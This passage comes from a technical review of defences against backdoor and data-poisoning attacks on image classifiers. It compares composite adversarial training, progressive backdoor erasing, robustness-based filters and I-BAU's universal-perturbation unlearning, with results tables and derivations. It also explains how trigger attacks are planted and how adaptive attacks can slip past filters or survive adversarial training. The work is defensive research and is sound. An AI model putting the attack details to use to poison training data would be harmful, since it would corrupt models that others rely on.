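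The 2023 experiments used a spatial budget of 0.05, an L∞ budget of 4/255 and β = 0.8. Suppose the adversarial perturbation would raise a pixel value by the full four steps of 1/255. If the random noise would also raise it by four steps, the value rises by 4. If the noise would lower it by four steps, the value still rises by 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.4, so the noise can't reverse the adversarial change. With β = 0.6, the rise could be as small as 0.8.

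Tests of each perturbation on its own are consistent with this. At β = 0.9, clean accuracy was one or two points higher than without mixing, and ASR hardly changed. At β = 0.6, the defence failed in most cases.

Composite training reduced ASR to below 10% for five of the six attacks. SIN's ASR fell considerably but stayed above 10%. The budget is a likely reason, because L∞ training alone had needed 12/255 to stop SIN and composite training allowed only 4/255. A larger budget would have reduced clean accuracy further on every dataset, including those without a SIN trigger.

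Composite training also greatly reduced the ASR of BadNets but failed to stop it completely when the poisoning rate was 5% or 10%. In discussing spatial training, Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker can rarely alter so much data, and they cite an attack that needed only 0.01% of a dataset. Their argument is reasonable for pictures scraped from the web, but less reassuring if a single supplier provides the data. A 10% poisoning rate is also common in tests of backdoor defences.

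The 2022 preprint had used smaller budgets (2/255 and 0.025), no random mixing and no SIN attack. Gao and colleagues obtained these results on CIFAR-10, with poisoning rates of 1% for the patches and 5% for the rest:

| Attack | ACC, standard training | ASR, standard training | ACC, composite training | ASR, composite training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 3 × 3 checkerboard | 94.7% | 100% | 81.3% | 2.6% |
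| Label-consistent | 94.5% | 88.6% | 82.2% | 0.2% |
| Blend, Hello Kitty | 94.5% | 98.5% | 82.1% | 3.7% |
| Blend, random pattern | 94.6% | 100% | 80.7% | 5.5% |
| WaNet | 93.6% | 95.0% | 81.4% | 1.8% |

Both perturbations were necessary. With spatial training alone, the Hello Kitty blend still had an ASR of about 80%, and L∞ training alone did not work against BadNets. On CIFAR-100, composite training lowered average clean accuracy from 75.9% to 56.2%, and a blended random pattern still succeeded 22.9% of the time. The tables do not report R-ACC, so the networks may still have misclassified many of the triggered images.

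Gao and colleagues also tried to break adversarial training with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. They optimised small changes to 1% of the images so that a network with L∞ training at 8/255 would learn a trigger. ASR stayed below 3%, but this is weak evidence of safety, because the same attack reached only 48.7% against standard training and an ordinary patch beats L∞ training at 8/255 almost every time. The experiment mainly shows that their optimisation did not work, which they attribute to the difficulty of the mathematical problem. They did not test the attack against composite training.

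Later work has mostly cited the composite method without adopting it. Zhao and Wressnegger object to the computation needed to run two searches for every batch, and their 2024 defence removes suspicious images before adversarial training begins. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) credits spatial and hybrid training with suppressing only "certain patch and transformation triggers". In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025), Zhao and Wressnegger defend by separating out the poisoned images, without any adversarial training, and report a worst-case ASR below 2% with little loss of accuracy.

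### Training on poisons instead of adversarial examples

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) keeps the structure of adversarial training but changes what the inner search looks for. The defender creates new poisoned images during training and teaches the network to resist them.

They focused mainly on targeted poisoning, which has no trigger. The attacker picks one photograph, say of a dog, and wants the trained network to classify it as a bird. The attacker makes faint changes to some correctly labelled bird pictures in the training data. In gradient matching, the strongest such attack they used, these changes make the bird pictures push the network's parameters in the same direction as a copy of the dog photograph labelled as a bird would.

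The defence imitates this attack inside every batch:

1. Split the batch at random into images that will play the part of poisons and images that will play the part of targets. In most experiments, 75% became poisons.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label among the poisons.
3. Alter the poisons with five steps of the attack, so that training on them would push the current network towards the wrong label on the targets.
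4. Train the network on the altered poisons and the unaltered targets, all with their original labels.

The original attack uses 250 steps, but five are enough here because the defender has the current network at hand, whereas a real attacker must guess what the network will look like.

Gradient matching attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded in 90% of 20 trials without the defence and in none with it. Clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%, and training time rose from 16 minutes to more than four hours. In these tests the attacker knew about the defence and prepared the poisons on a network trained in the same way.

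The loss of accuracy was smaller than with ordinary adversarial training. When the defender retrains only the last layer of a network, L∞ training at 8/255 cut the success rate of another targeted attack from 100% to 5% but left an ACC of 77.8%. Training on poisons cut the success rate to 10% and left an ACC of 88.6%. But two methods that filter out unusual images stopped the attack completely, kept ACC above 91% and took less than ten minutes, compared with about 40. Geiping and colleagues note that this setting favours filters. Poisons also had to make up more than half of each batch, because at half the attack still succeeded 70% of the time.

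One test used the hidden-trigger attack, in which the trigger is a patch that appears only at test time. The attacker faintly alters training images so that the network's internal features for them resemble those for images with the patch. When only the last layer was retrained, the attack succeeded 55.6% of the time without a defence. Training on imitations of the same attack reduced this to 24.8%, while training on poisons from gradient matching, a stronger attack, reduced it to 3.3%.

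Visible patches were harder to defend against. Geiping and colleagues put a 4 × 4 trigger patch, either a noisy checkerboard or a Firefox logo, on 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, all from one class. They compared several ways of creating practice patches during training.

| Practice patches during training | Success of noise trigger | Success of logo trigger | ACC (noise trigger) | Time (noise trigger) |
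|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% | 91.8% | 17 minutes |
| Worst-case patch found by optimisation | 62.7% | 79.9% | 91.8% | 6 hours 8 minutes |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% | 92.0% | 20 minutes |
| Piece of another training image | 25.8% | 25.6% | 91.4% | 17 minutes |

The only truly adversarial version was by far the slowest, and it hardly helped. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the worst patch is hard to find by optimisation. The best version was CutMix, a standard data augmentation that pastes a piece of one training image into another, and it took no extra time. With CutMix, the clean-label triggers still worked on about a quarter of the test images. When Gao and colleagues tried CutMix, it weakened clean-label patches but gave poor protection against dirty-label ones.

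### What a proof can guarantee

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical guarantee for a related problem, in which attackers plant no trigger but try to ruin a model's accuracy on ordinary images. They make faint changes to the training images and keep the labels correct, hoping that the network will learn the changes instead of the pictures.

The proof is short. Suppose the attacker has changed each image x into x̂ and has moved it by no more than ε. The original image then lies within ε of the poisoned one. Adversarial training with budget ε considers the worst image within that distance of x̂, and the loss on the worst image is at least as large as the loss on x. So for every example,

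L(f(x), y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x̂ + δ), y).

This means that, averaged over the data, the adversarial loss on the poisoned images is at least as large as the ordinary loss on the clean images, so a defender who makes the adversarial loss small also makes the ordinary loss small.

In the experiments, six attacks with a budget of 8/255 reduced the clean accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 94.6% to between 9.4% and 61.4% under standard training. With PGD training at the same budget, accuracy was between 82.8% and 86.7%, close to the 85.2% it achieved on unpoisoned data. Random noise barely helped. One of the attacks added a fixed random pattern to all images of a class, creating a shortcut much like a trigger. PGD training raised accuracy on that dataset from 10.1% to 84.6%.

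The theorem gives no such guarantee against backdoors. It assumes that labels are correct, which excludes dirty-label attacks, and that changes to the images are no larger than the budget, which excludes most patches. More fundamentally, it bounds the loss only on clean images, where a backdoored model already does well, and not on images with a trigger.

An attacker can also undermine adversarial training without using a trigger. In a follow-up, *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) targeted the network's resistance to adversarial examples instead of its clean accuracy. The attack changed every training image slightly so that it became easier to classify by its brittle features, and a network trained with PGD at 8/255 then relied on those features. Clean accuracy rose from 82.2% to 88.1%, but accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack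 fell from 50.6% to 37.6%. A defender who checked only clean accuracy would therefore miss the damage.

The remedy was to train with a larger perturbation budget. An attacker who moves an image by ε in training and by another ε at test time moves it by at most 2ε in total, so a budget of 2ε is always sufficient in theory. In practice, 14/255 was enough to bring accuracy under PGD back to 52.9%, with a clean accuracy of 80.0%.

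*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (2023) again tested an attack on clean accuracy, and this time the attack worked against networks adversarially trained with a budget at least as large as the attacker's. The attack makes different classes share features, for example by pulling each image towards the centre of the nearest other class (*A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, 2025). This does not refute the 2021 theorem, because the theorem's upper bound helps only if training can make it small, and training can't do that when the classes overlap.

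An experiment in the 2021 paper is closer to the problem of an unknown trigger. Each training image had a handwritten digit in the top half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the bottom half, and both halves predicted the label. Networks with standard training used only the digit. When the researchers replaced the digits at random, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Adversarial training with an L∞ budget of 0.3 on the whole image, which an earlier group had tried, did not prevent this drop.

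Tao and colleagues then let the search change the digit without limit but kept the photograph fixed. The resulting network correctly classified 91.2% of images with random digits. Adversarial training can therefore remove even a large and very easily learned shortcut, if the defender knows where it is in the image.

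## What do adversarial attacks reveal about a backdoored model?

An adversarial attack on a backdoored model can expose the target class and, for many triggers, the poisoned training images. Clean images often move into the target class when an attack changes them slightly. Triggered images often take longer to leave the target class, and many then return to their true class. Defenders can therefore repair a model by training it on attacked clean images, or look for poisoned data by measuring how well each training image withstands an attack. Both approaches work better for some triggers than others.

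### Clean images drift towards the target class

An untargeted attack is meant to cause any wrong answer, rather than a particular one. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the wrong answers spread almost evenly over the other nine classes, with about 11% in each. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) ran untargeted attacks on backdoored networks and found that at least 40% of the adversarial examples were classified as the backdoor's target class.

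This happened whichever of the ten classes was the target, and with blended, warped and sine-wave triggers. It also happened in "all-to-all" attacks, where the trigger moves each class to the next one in the list. Adversarial examples made from one class were then mostly classified as the next class, so the effect can't come from a single class that inputs are misclassified as for some other reason. In their 2024 extension, Niu and colleagues report the same pattern for L2 and L∞ budgets and for an attack algorithm other than PGD.

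*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) had already suggested that the two kinds of attack might be related because both add a feature that the model treats as evidence for a class. Someone making an adversarial example has to find such a feature in the finished model, whereas a backdoor attacker puts one there during training. A search for misleading features is then likely to find the planted one. Mu and colleagues suspect that the search activates "backdoor neurons", the ones that respond to the trigger.

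Mu and colleagues tested this by comparing the output of the last convolutional layer for adversarial and triggered images. With WaNet, the average distance between them was 48.1 when the adversarial examples came from a clean network and 15.9 when they came from the backdoored one. With the blend attack, the distance fell from 124.2 to 75.1. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because features so close to the output largely determine the predicted class. Two images that the network assigns to the same class will tend to have similar features there, whatever the reason for the assignment. In Mu and colleagues' plot of the features, ordinary images of the target class lie in the same region.

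Karayalçin and colleagues measured backdoor directions in vision transformers, which provide a more direct test of the resemblance. It was mostly absent for a BadNets patch, so it is probably less universal than Mu and colleagues concluded from an older type of image network.

### A theorem for linear models

Mu and colleagues also prove a version of their claim for a linear classifier, which scores each of K classes by a weighted sum of the pixel values. The attacker adds the same pattern P to ℓ training images. The theorem assumes that the classifier separates the original images perfectly, with a margin τ large enough that a small change in the weights doesn't change any predictions. The 2024 version also limits the perturbation budget and assumes that the images lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than pixel values.

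Under these assumptions, part of any untargeted perturbation r must point in the direction of the trigger. If r_P is that part, then

|r_P| / |r| ≥ cA / √(c²A² + (A + B)²)

where A = ℓ|P|², B = √2·K / (e^τ + K) and c = √2 − 1, about 0.41. The guaranteed share grows with the number of poisoned images, the size of the trigger and the margin.

Mu and colleagues conclude that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger, which overstates the result. The theorem's lower bound on the cosine similarity between the two never exceeds 0.38, so they could always be 67.5° apart. A similarity of 0.38 is still far above chance, since a random direction in the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would typically have a similarity of about 0.02 to the trigger. The theorem does not cover deep networks or triggers, such as warps, that do not add a fixed pattern.

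### Repairing a model with its own adversarial examples

Suppose the target class is "ship". An attack on a photograph of a horse finds a small change that makes the backdoored model classify it as a ship, probably by activating some of the neurons that respond to the trigger. If the defender then trains the model on this altered photograph with the label "horse", it learns not to rely on those neurons to identify ships. Over many images, the same internal features appear with every label, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class. The effect is similar to training on triggered images with correct labels, but the defender doesn't need to see the trigger.

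Here the attack starts from mostly clean images with mostly correct labels. In adversarial training on poisoned data, by contrast, triggered images keep the attacker's label, and the training can reinforce the backdoor.

Progressive Backdoor Erasing (PBE) begins with a random sample of the possibly poisoned training data and repeats three steps:

1. Run an untargeted attack on the sample against the current model, and fine-tune the model on the resulting adversarial examples with the labels from the dataset.
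2. Fine-tune the model again on the unaltered images, to restore the clean accuracy lost in the previous step.
3. Give every training image to both the original backdoored model and the repaired one. Compare their class scores by cosine similarity, which is high when the scores follow the same pattern. Keep the images with the highest similarity as the next sample.

The comparison works because the two models should give the same label to a clean picture of a horse, but when the picture contains a trigger, the backdoored model will label it "ship" and the repaired model will label it "horse" if the repair has worked. Early rounds keep only the top 10% or 20% of the training images because the repair is still poor, and later rounds keep about 70%.

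In one run against the blend attack, the ranking's average precision rose from 0.25 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect ranking. These scores probably measure how well the ranking finds poisoned images, because 90% of the data is clean and even the worst possible ranking would score about 0.75 at finding clean images.

A defender with a clean set can skip the filtering and run the first two steps once. Mu and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. The clean set had about 2,500 images, and they also fine-tuned on it without adversarial examples. Each cell gives ACC, then ASR.

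| Attack | Backdoored model | Plain fine-tuning | PBE with a clean set | PBE without a clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.7%, 100% | 85.8%, 6.5% | 94.2%, 1.1% | 94.0%, 11.3% |
| Blend | 94.6%, 100% | 87.5%, 11.3% | 94.0%, 0.9% | 93.0%, 1.2% |
| Sine wave | 94.8%, 99.0% | 87.3%, 4.1% | 93.4%, 1.4% | 93.6%, 1.8% |
| WaNet | 94.2%, 99.5% | 93.4%, 12.8% | 94.3%, 0.5% | 93.7%, 0.9% |

Plain fine-tuning also produced most of the fall in ASR on CIFAR-10, so the adversarial examples account only for the last few points and for much of the preserved accuracy. They mattered more on Tiny-ImageNet, where plain fine-tuning left the BadNets patch with an ASR of 99.3% and WaNet with 77.5%, while PBE with a clean set reduced them to 1.7% and 5.3%. The BadNets result is hard to explain if adversarial examples never engage a patch's mechanism, as the transformer experiments might suggest.

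Without a clean set, the BadNets patch kept an attack success rate of 11.3%. Mu and colleagues explain that a few poisoned images are enough to plant this backdoor and that their filter misses some.

Mu and colleagues also chose different perturbation settings for each backdoor attack, whereas a real defender who does not know the trigger would have to use one setting for all attacks. They do not report R-ACC either, so it is unclear how many triggered images the repaired models classified correctly. Later methods choose more carefully which adversarial examples to train on.

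### The 2024 extension

Niu and colleagues made three changes to PBE to create Progressive Unified Defense (PUD). They average the repaired models from successive rounds, which gives a more stable model for judging the data. They add SPECTRE, an existing filter for detecting statistical outliers among the training images. Finally, they make the model unlearn the images judged to be poisoned by adjusting its weights to raise the loss on those images, with a penalty that keeps important weights from changing too much.

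PUD needs only a small extra dataset, which may itself contain poisoned examples, rather than the full training set. On CIFAR-10, with a sample of 10% of the training data, models backdoored with the BadNets patch had an ASR of 1.4% and an ACC of 93.3% after PUD, compared with 3.4% and 87.9% after PBE on a sample of the same size. For the sine-wave trigger, ASR was 0.3% with PUD and 3.5% with PBE.

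The two filters make different mistakes. Among 500 poisoned BadNets images, SPECTRE found 488 and the comparison of models found 455. Among 5,000, SPECTRE found 4,259 and the comparison found 4,941. PUD, which uses both, found 499 and 4,992. Finding most of the poisoned images is not enough if the next step is ordinary training. When Niu and colleagues removed the images that SPECTRE had flagged and retrained from scratch, the BadNets patch still worked 93.1% of the time.

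When each change was added to PBE separately and tested against the blend attack, unlearning reduced ASR most, from 1.15% to 0.48%. SPECTRE mainly improved resistance to adversarial examples, raising accuracy under attack from 50.6% to 61.1%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 90.9% to 92.4%. All three changes together nearly doubled the computation required.

As the backdoor disappears, the first step turns into normal adversarial training, so PUD should also protect against adversarial examples. Niu and colleagues report that PUD has 76.1% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.5% for standard adversarial training, and higher clean accuracy (92.3% compared with 89.5%). Networks trained with PGD usually reach only 45–50% under attacks with a budget of 8/255, so the attack used here was probably weaker.

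### Triggered images are harder to flip

In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from the triggered images instead. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of six backdoor attacks, trained a network on each resulting dataset, and ran PGD on every training image until the network's prediction changed. Poisoned images generally needed more steps than clean ones. When the prediction for a poisoned image changed, it changed to the true class in at least 40% of cases.

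A stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" shows why this might happen. The sticker makes the network very confident in that label, so each small step of the attack has little effect on the output. Once the perturbation overcomes the sticker's influence, the network often classifies the image as a stop sign, because the rest of the picture still shows one.

The model's answer can return to the true class only with dirty labels, because in a clean-label attack any change moves the answer away from the true class. Sine-wave triggers come from a clean-label attack, so Yin and colleagues presumably used a version with changed labels.

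Their defence, Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense (AIBD), uses both observations:

1. Train a network on all the data, which produces a backdoored model.
2. Run PGD on each training image. Record the number of steps k before the answer changes, and the class it changes to.
3. Multiply k by (1 − sigmoid(gradient)), where the gradient is that of the loss with respect to the image. Poisoned images usually have smaller gradients, so this widens the gap between them and clean images.
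4. Rank the images by this score and treat the top 20% as poisoned. Replace their labels with the classes that PGD reached, and retrain.
5. If clean accuracy is too low, reduce the cut-off to 18%, then 16%, and so on down to 2%. Stop at the largest cut-off for which accuracy is stable.

The cut-off has to shrink because the defender doesn't know the poisoning rate. If 10% of the 50,000 images are poisoned, a cut-off of 20% includes at least 5,000 clean images. PGD has by definition moved each of those to a wrong class, so relabelling gives them wrong labels, and clean accuracy falls noticeably within five epochs. A cut-off below the true rate leaves poisoned images in the data, which raises ASR. The defender can't measure ASR without the trigger, so the safest choice is the largest cut-off that doesn't hurt accuracy.

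On average over the six attacks, AIBD reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to 0.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.6% to 0.1% on German traffic signs. Clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to 85.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.9% to 95.8% on the traffic signs. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was low both before and after the defence because Yin and colleagues trained without the usual data augmentation (random crops and flips), which they say can weaken a backdoor.

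They also tried other ways of treating the flagged images:

| Treatment of flagged images (CIFAR-10) | Average ACC | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 78.5% | 2.8% |
| Random labels | 83.2% | 1.3% |
| Labels found by PGD | 85.0% | 0.3% |

Random labels worked nearly as well as labels from PGD. Most of the protection therefore comes from separating the trigger from its single label, and recovering the true label adds a little accuracy. AIBD worked less well at poisoning rates of 1% and 20%. At 1%, the backdoor is weaker and the poisoned images stand out less, and even the smallest cut-off, 2%, flags at least one clean image for every poisoned one.

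### Faint triggers and the three-stage method

Zhao and Wressnegger found a more limited difference between poisoned and clean images. They attacked training images with a budget of only 2/255 and five steps. The model's predictions mostly stayed the same for images with BadNets or Trojan patches, but images with a Hello Kitty blend, a WaNet warp or a sample-specific noise trigger were as easy to flip as clean ones. *NCCR* (2025) offers the explanation that a conspicuous trigger can place an image very far from the boundary between two classes, whereas a small perturbation can destroy a faint trigger, so an image with a faint trigger may be even more fragile than a clean image.

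This conflicts with Yin and colleagues, who report that AIBD found 97.3% of blended images at the same poisoning rate. The strength of the trigger may explain part of the disagreement. Zhao and Wressnegger blended the cartoon at α = 0.1, and they found that images resist perturbation better when the backdoor attack is more successful. Yin and colleagues trained without augmentation, which could have produced stronger backdoors. They also counted steps, which can reveal differences that a pass-or-fail test misses. None of this fully explains the results for WaNet, whose images were among the hardest to flip in one study and among the easiest in the other.

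Zhao and Wressnegger designed a method that does not need to find the faint triggers. L∞ adversarial training at 8/255 already suppresses them but fails against patches, while a test with small perturbations finds the patches. Their three stages combine the two:

1. Train a network normally on all the data for 20 epochs.
2. Attack every training image with a budget of 2/255 and calculate the loss. The losses form two groups, and an automatic threshold separates them. Discard the group with low losses, whose answers withstood the attack.
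3. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images, using PGD adversarial training with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack (CIFAR-10) | Poison left after stage 2 | ASR after normal training on what is left | ASR after stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.13% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Trojan patch | 0.06% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Stripe trigger that varies | 0.32% | 99.9% | 6.9% |
| Hello Kitty blend | 10.04% | 100% | 2.6% |
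| WaNet | 11.52% | 98.6% | 3.3% |

The filter did not help against the blend or WaNet triggers, and the share of poisoned images rose slightly in both cases, but adversarial training then suppressed both backdoors. Patch triggers also need this last stage. With the stripe trigger, filtering left only about 130 poisoned images (0.32% of the data), yet normal training on that data still produced a nearly perfect backdoor.

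The highest ASR after all three stages was 6.9% on CIFAR-10, 3.3% on German traffic signs and 5.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. Average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.9%, compared with about 93% for normal training on the same filtered data. Almost all of that loss comes from adversarial training, which gave 83.4% clean accuracy without the filter. The network classified 47% of images correctly under PGD, so the loss of clean accuracy may be acceptable to someone who also wants protection from adversarial examples.

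The method performed worst against WaNet at a 20% poisoning rate, where ASR was 14.3% and ACC was 72.2%. In this setting, WaNet adds two images with a randomly altered warp for every poisoned image, so the attacker had modified 60% of the dataset.

### Erasing everything except the backdoor

*How to Train a Backdoor-Robust Model on a Poisoned Dataset* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar test but doesn't rely on it to find the poison directly. Its method, AdvrBD, replaces a randomly placed patch of each image with an adversarial pattern and measures how much the model's class probabilities change. They changed little for most images poisoned with BadNets or a Hello Kitty blend. The blend had α = 0.2, twice the strength used by Zhao and Wressnegger, which may be why this trigger appeared robust.

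A related theorem covers a simplified model that classifies an image by its similarity to the training images. It shows that a triggered image keeps the target label under perturbation as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones. But the experiments used poisoning rates of 5% to 20%, far from equal numbers, so the theorem gives the method little support.

In practice, the test results for clean and poisoned images overlapped. Pu and colleagues therefore use the test only to pick images that are almost certainly clean, those whose probabilities change most. They make the model unlearn these images while it continues to train on the rest. Over several rounds, the model loses its ability to classify ordinary pictures but keeps the backdoor. Only the trigger still leads it to the label in the dataset, so any training image it now gets wrong is probably clean. The defender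 then trains a fresh model on the clean images. That model can then relabel the poisoned images to make them useful for training.

On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, AdvrBD reduced the average success rate of eight attacks from 74.5% to 0.3%, while accuracy fell from 85.8% to 84.3%. With relabelling, the attack success rate was 0.03% and accuracy was 86.7%. Accuracy fell much further on Imagenette, a set of only 9,469 larger photographs, from an average of 94.1% over five attacks to 70.2%. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the dataset, since a model trained on so few pictures loses accuracy when even some are missing.

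### When clean images are judged to be poisoned

Every filter flags some clean images, and the damage depends on what the defender does with them. Discarding them does relatively little harm. For the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, Zhao and Wressnegger's filter discarded nearly 4,000 of the 45,000 clean images, but these were images the network already classified easily, which contribute less to training than images near the boundary between classes. On unpoisoned German traffic signs, the filter discarded half of the dataset, but accuracy was still 87.4%, compared with 89.3% for adversarial training on the full dataset.

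Wrong labels do more harm than missing images, so AIBD has to keep lowering its cut-off. With the final cut-off, it flagged 1.35% of clean images, or about 600 of 45,000. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it reduced ACC from 88.3% to 87.3%.

Unlearning clean images can be even worse. Anti-Backdoor Learning always unlearns the 1% of images it ranks as most suspicious, and in Yin and colleagues' comparison it reduced ACC on the same unpoisoned data from 88.3% to 66.8%. Zhao and Wressnegger measured 91.3% for that method on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, so the damage depends on the settings. Any defender who unlearns flagged images without knowing whether there is an attack still runs this risk.

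Some repairs tolerate these mistakes better. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) describes a method that corrects a model's internal activations during use. When 10% or 20% of the inputs flagged as poisoned were clean, accuracy on triggered images stayed close to normal in most cases, and declined only gradually as the share of clean inputs grew.

Detection has improved since these methods appeared. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that detectors based on the statistics of a class can flag unusual but harmless images and miss poisoned ones that blend in. Their detector uses a small clean set to estimate what each image's features would look like without poison. On average over twelve attacks, it found more than 99.5% of poisoned images and flagged fewer than 2% of clean ones. However, when poison is rare, false alarms can still outnumber poisoned images. If 500 of 50,000 images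 are poisoned, a detector that flags 2% of clean images would flag 990 of them, about two for every poisoned one.

### When the attacker anticipates the test

An attacker who knows the defender looks for unusually robust images can try to make poisoned images behave like clean ones. Pu and colleagues tested AdvrBD against three attacks they call adaptive. These attacks add "cover" images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the network can't rely on the trigger alone. One attack also makes the trigger work only on images from a single class. AdvrBD reduced ASR on CIFAR-10 to 0% for all three.

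This result is limited evidence about a determined attacker, because none of the three attacks was optimised against AdvrBD's own test. Other researchers had designed them to evade earlier detectors, mainly those that rely on poisoned images standing apart in the network's internal features. The attacks were also fairly weak at these settings, with an ASR between 37% and 63% before any defence.

Attackers can evade a robustness test by using faint triggers, as the blend and WaNet results show. A defence with two different checks is harder to evade, because a change that helps an attack pass one may make it more likely to fail the other. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) combines two checks without using adversarial attacks. The first flags images whose features are far from those of clean examples, which exposes strong backdoors. The second flags images whose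 labels differ from the model's predictions, which exposes weak backdoors but fails when the model learns the backdoor early and starts to predict the attacker's labels.

Zhao and Wressnegger's method has a similar advantage. A trigger strong enough to survive adversarial training usually makes its images so robust that the filter discards them, while fainter triggers that pass the filter usually don't survive the training. The Grond attack may be an exception, since its trigger is a faint perturbation and it kept its success rate under adversarial training. Grond appeared after the three-stage method, and none of the seven attacks Zhao and Wressnegger tested is similar to it.

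## Can a trigger be unlearned without knowing what it looks like?

A defender can often make a model unlearn a trigger without seeing it. The defender searches for a single pattern that makes the model misclassify many clean images, then trains the model to classify those images correctly with the pattern on them. The pattern stands in for the trigger, although it may look quite different. With a few thousand clean images, this worked against most attacks tried on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. With a hundred or fewer, test results conflict, and it seems safer to weaken some of the model's weights than to retrain them all.

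### One pattern for all images

Progressive Backdoor Erasing looks for a separate change to each image. But a trigger usually works on almost any image, so Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, search only for changes that do the same. Their method, Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU), has the objective

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

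Here x₁ to xₙ are the images in the clean set, yᵢ are their correct labels and C is the perturbation budget. Ordinary adversarial training puts the maximum inside the sum:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ C of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

Each image then has its own δᵢ. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, that search can adjust more than 15 million values, while I-BAU's can adjust only 3,072. I-BAU's single pattern, called a universal perturbation, has to make the model misclassify horses, trucks and frogs alike. Networks trained on unpoisoned data also have universal perturbations, so finding one does not prove there is a backdoor. In a backdoored model, though, the trigger is a universal perturbation that the attacker has made unusually effective.

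Sharing the pattern also makes a large budget practical. Zeng and colleagues used an L2 budget of 10, with pixel values between 0 and 1. This is about 20 times the 128/255 that Gao and colleagues used against the Hello Kitty blend. A white 3 × 3 patch on a black background changes 27 values by 1 each, so its L2 size is √27, or about 5.2, which is within the budget. If the search could change every image separately by as much as the budget allows, it could destroy much of what the model needs to recognise them.

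### The unknown target class

An attacker wants a trigger that makes the target class likely. The defender doesn't know the target class, so I-BAU searches for a pattern that makes the correct class unlikely, whichever wrong class the model predicts. One search can therefore cover every possible target, even in an all-to-all attack, but it may find a pattern that has nothing to do with the backdoor.

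Earlier methods tested the classes one at a time. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that moves images into each class and flags any class whose pattern is unusually small. It then adds that pattern to images and fine-tunes the model on them with their correct labels. TABOR works similarly, and DeepInspect trains a second network to generate the patterns.

Zeng and colleagues describe all three as special cases of their objective. The reconstruction is the inner maximisation and the fine-tuning is the outer minimisation, but the earlier methods solve the two separately, without accounting for how changing the model alters the worst pattern. The match is slightly inexact, since these methods push images towards a chosen label rather than away from the correct one.

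They also need most classes to be free of triggers, or no pattern will stand out as unusually small. In an all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse left an attack success rate of 82.9%, and TABOR detected no trigger.

### Why alternating the two steps was unstable

The obvious way to solve the objective is to find a universal perturbation, update the model on images that carry it, and repeat. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times on a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor. The attack success rate varied widely between runs, and within a run it tended to fall, but slowly and erratically.

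The standard algorithm for universal perturbations finds a change for each image and adds the changes together, so they can cancel out. If a pixel must be brighter for one image and darker for the next, the sum may have no effect on either.

The other reason is that adversarial training treats δ as fixed while updating the model. Danskin's theorem justifies this if δ is the worst possible pattern, but in practice the search stops before finding that pattern. Zeng and colleagues add that the theorem requires a convex loss, but its usual form does not, so the unfinished search is the more serious problem.

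### The implicit hypergradient

I-BAU corrects the update for the unfinished search. Write H(δ, θ) for the average loss and δ(θ) for the pattern that the search finds when the model's parameters are θ. A change in θ affects the loss in two ways. It changes how the model treats the current pattern, and it changes which pattern the search would find. By the chain rule, the full gradient is

∇H(δ(θ), θ) = ∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

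The first term is the direct gradient, which ordinary adversarial training uses. Both ∂H/∂θ and ∂H/∂δ are easy to compute. The difficult part is dδ/dθ, which measures how the pattern changes when the model changes.

The implicit function theorem gives this response without retracing the search. At a maximum inside the budget, the loss is flat in δ, so ∂H/∂δ = 0. If θ changes a little, δ has to move just enough to keep the slope at zero, which means that

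dδ/dθ = −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ · ∂²H/∂δ∂θ

The full gradient with this response in it is the implicit hypergradient.

A one-dimensional example shows what the correction does. Suppose that the model has a single parameter θ, the pattern is a single number δ, and the loss is H = 2θδ − δ². The worst pattern is δ = θ, where the loss is θ², so the worst-case loss has a slope of 2θ. At θ = 3, the worst pattern is 3 and the correct slope is 6. Now suppose the search stops early, at δ = 2:

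1. The direct gradient is 2δ = 4, which is a third too small.
2. The slope in δ is 2θ − 2δ = 2. It would be zero if the search had finished.
3. The second derivative in δ is −2 and the mixed derivative is 2, so the response is −2/(−2) = 1.
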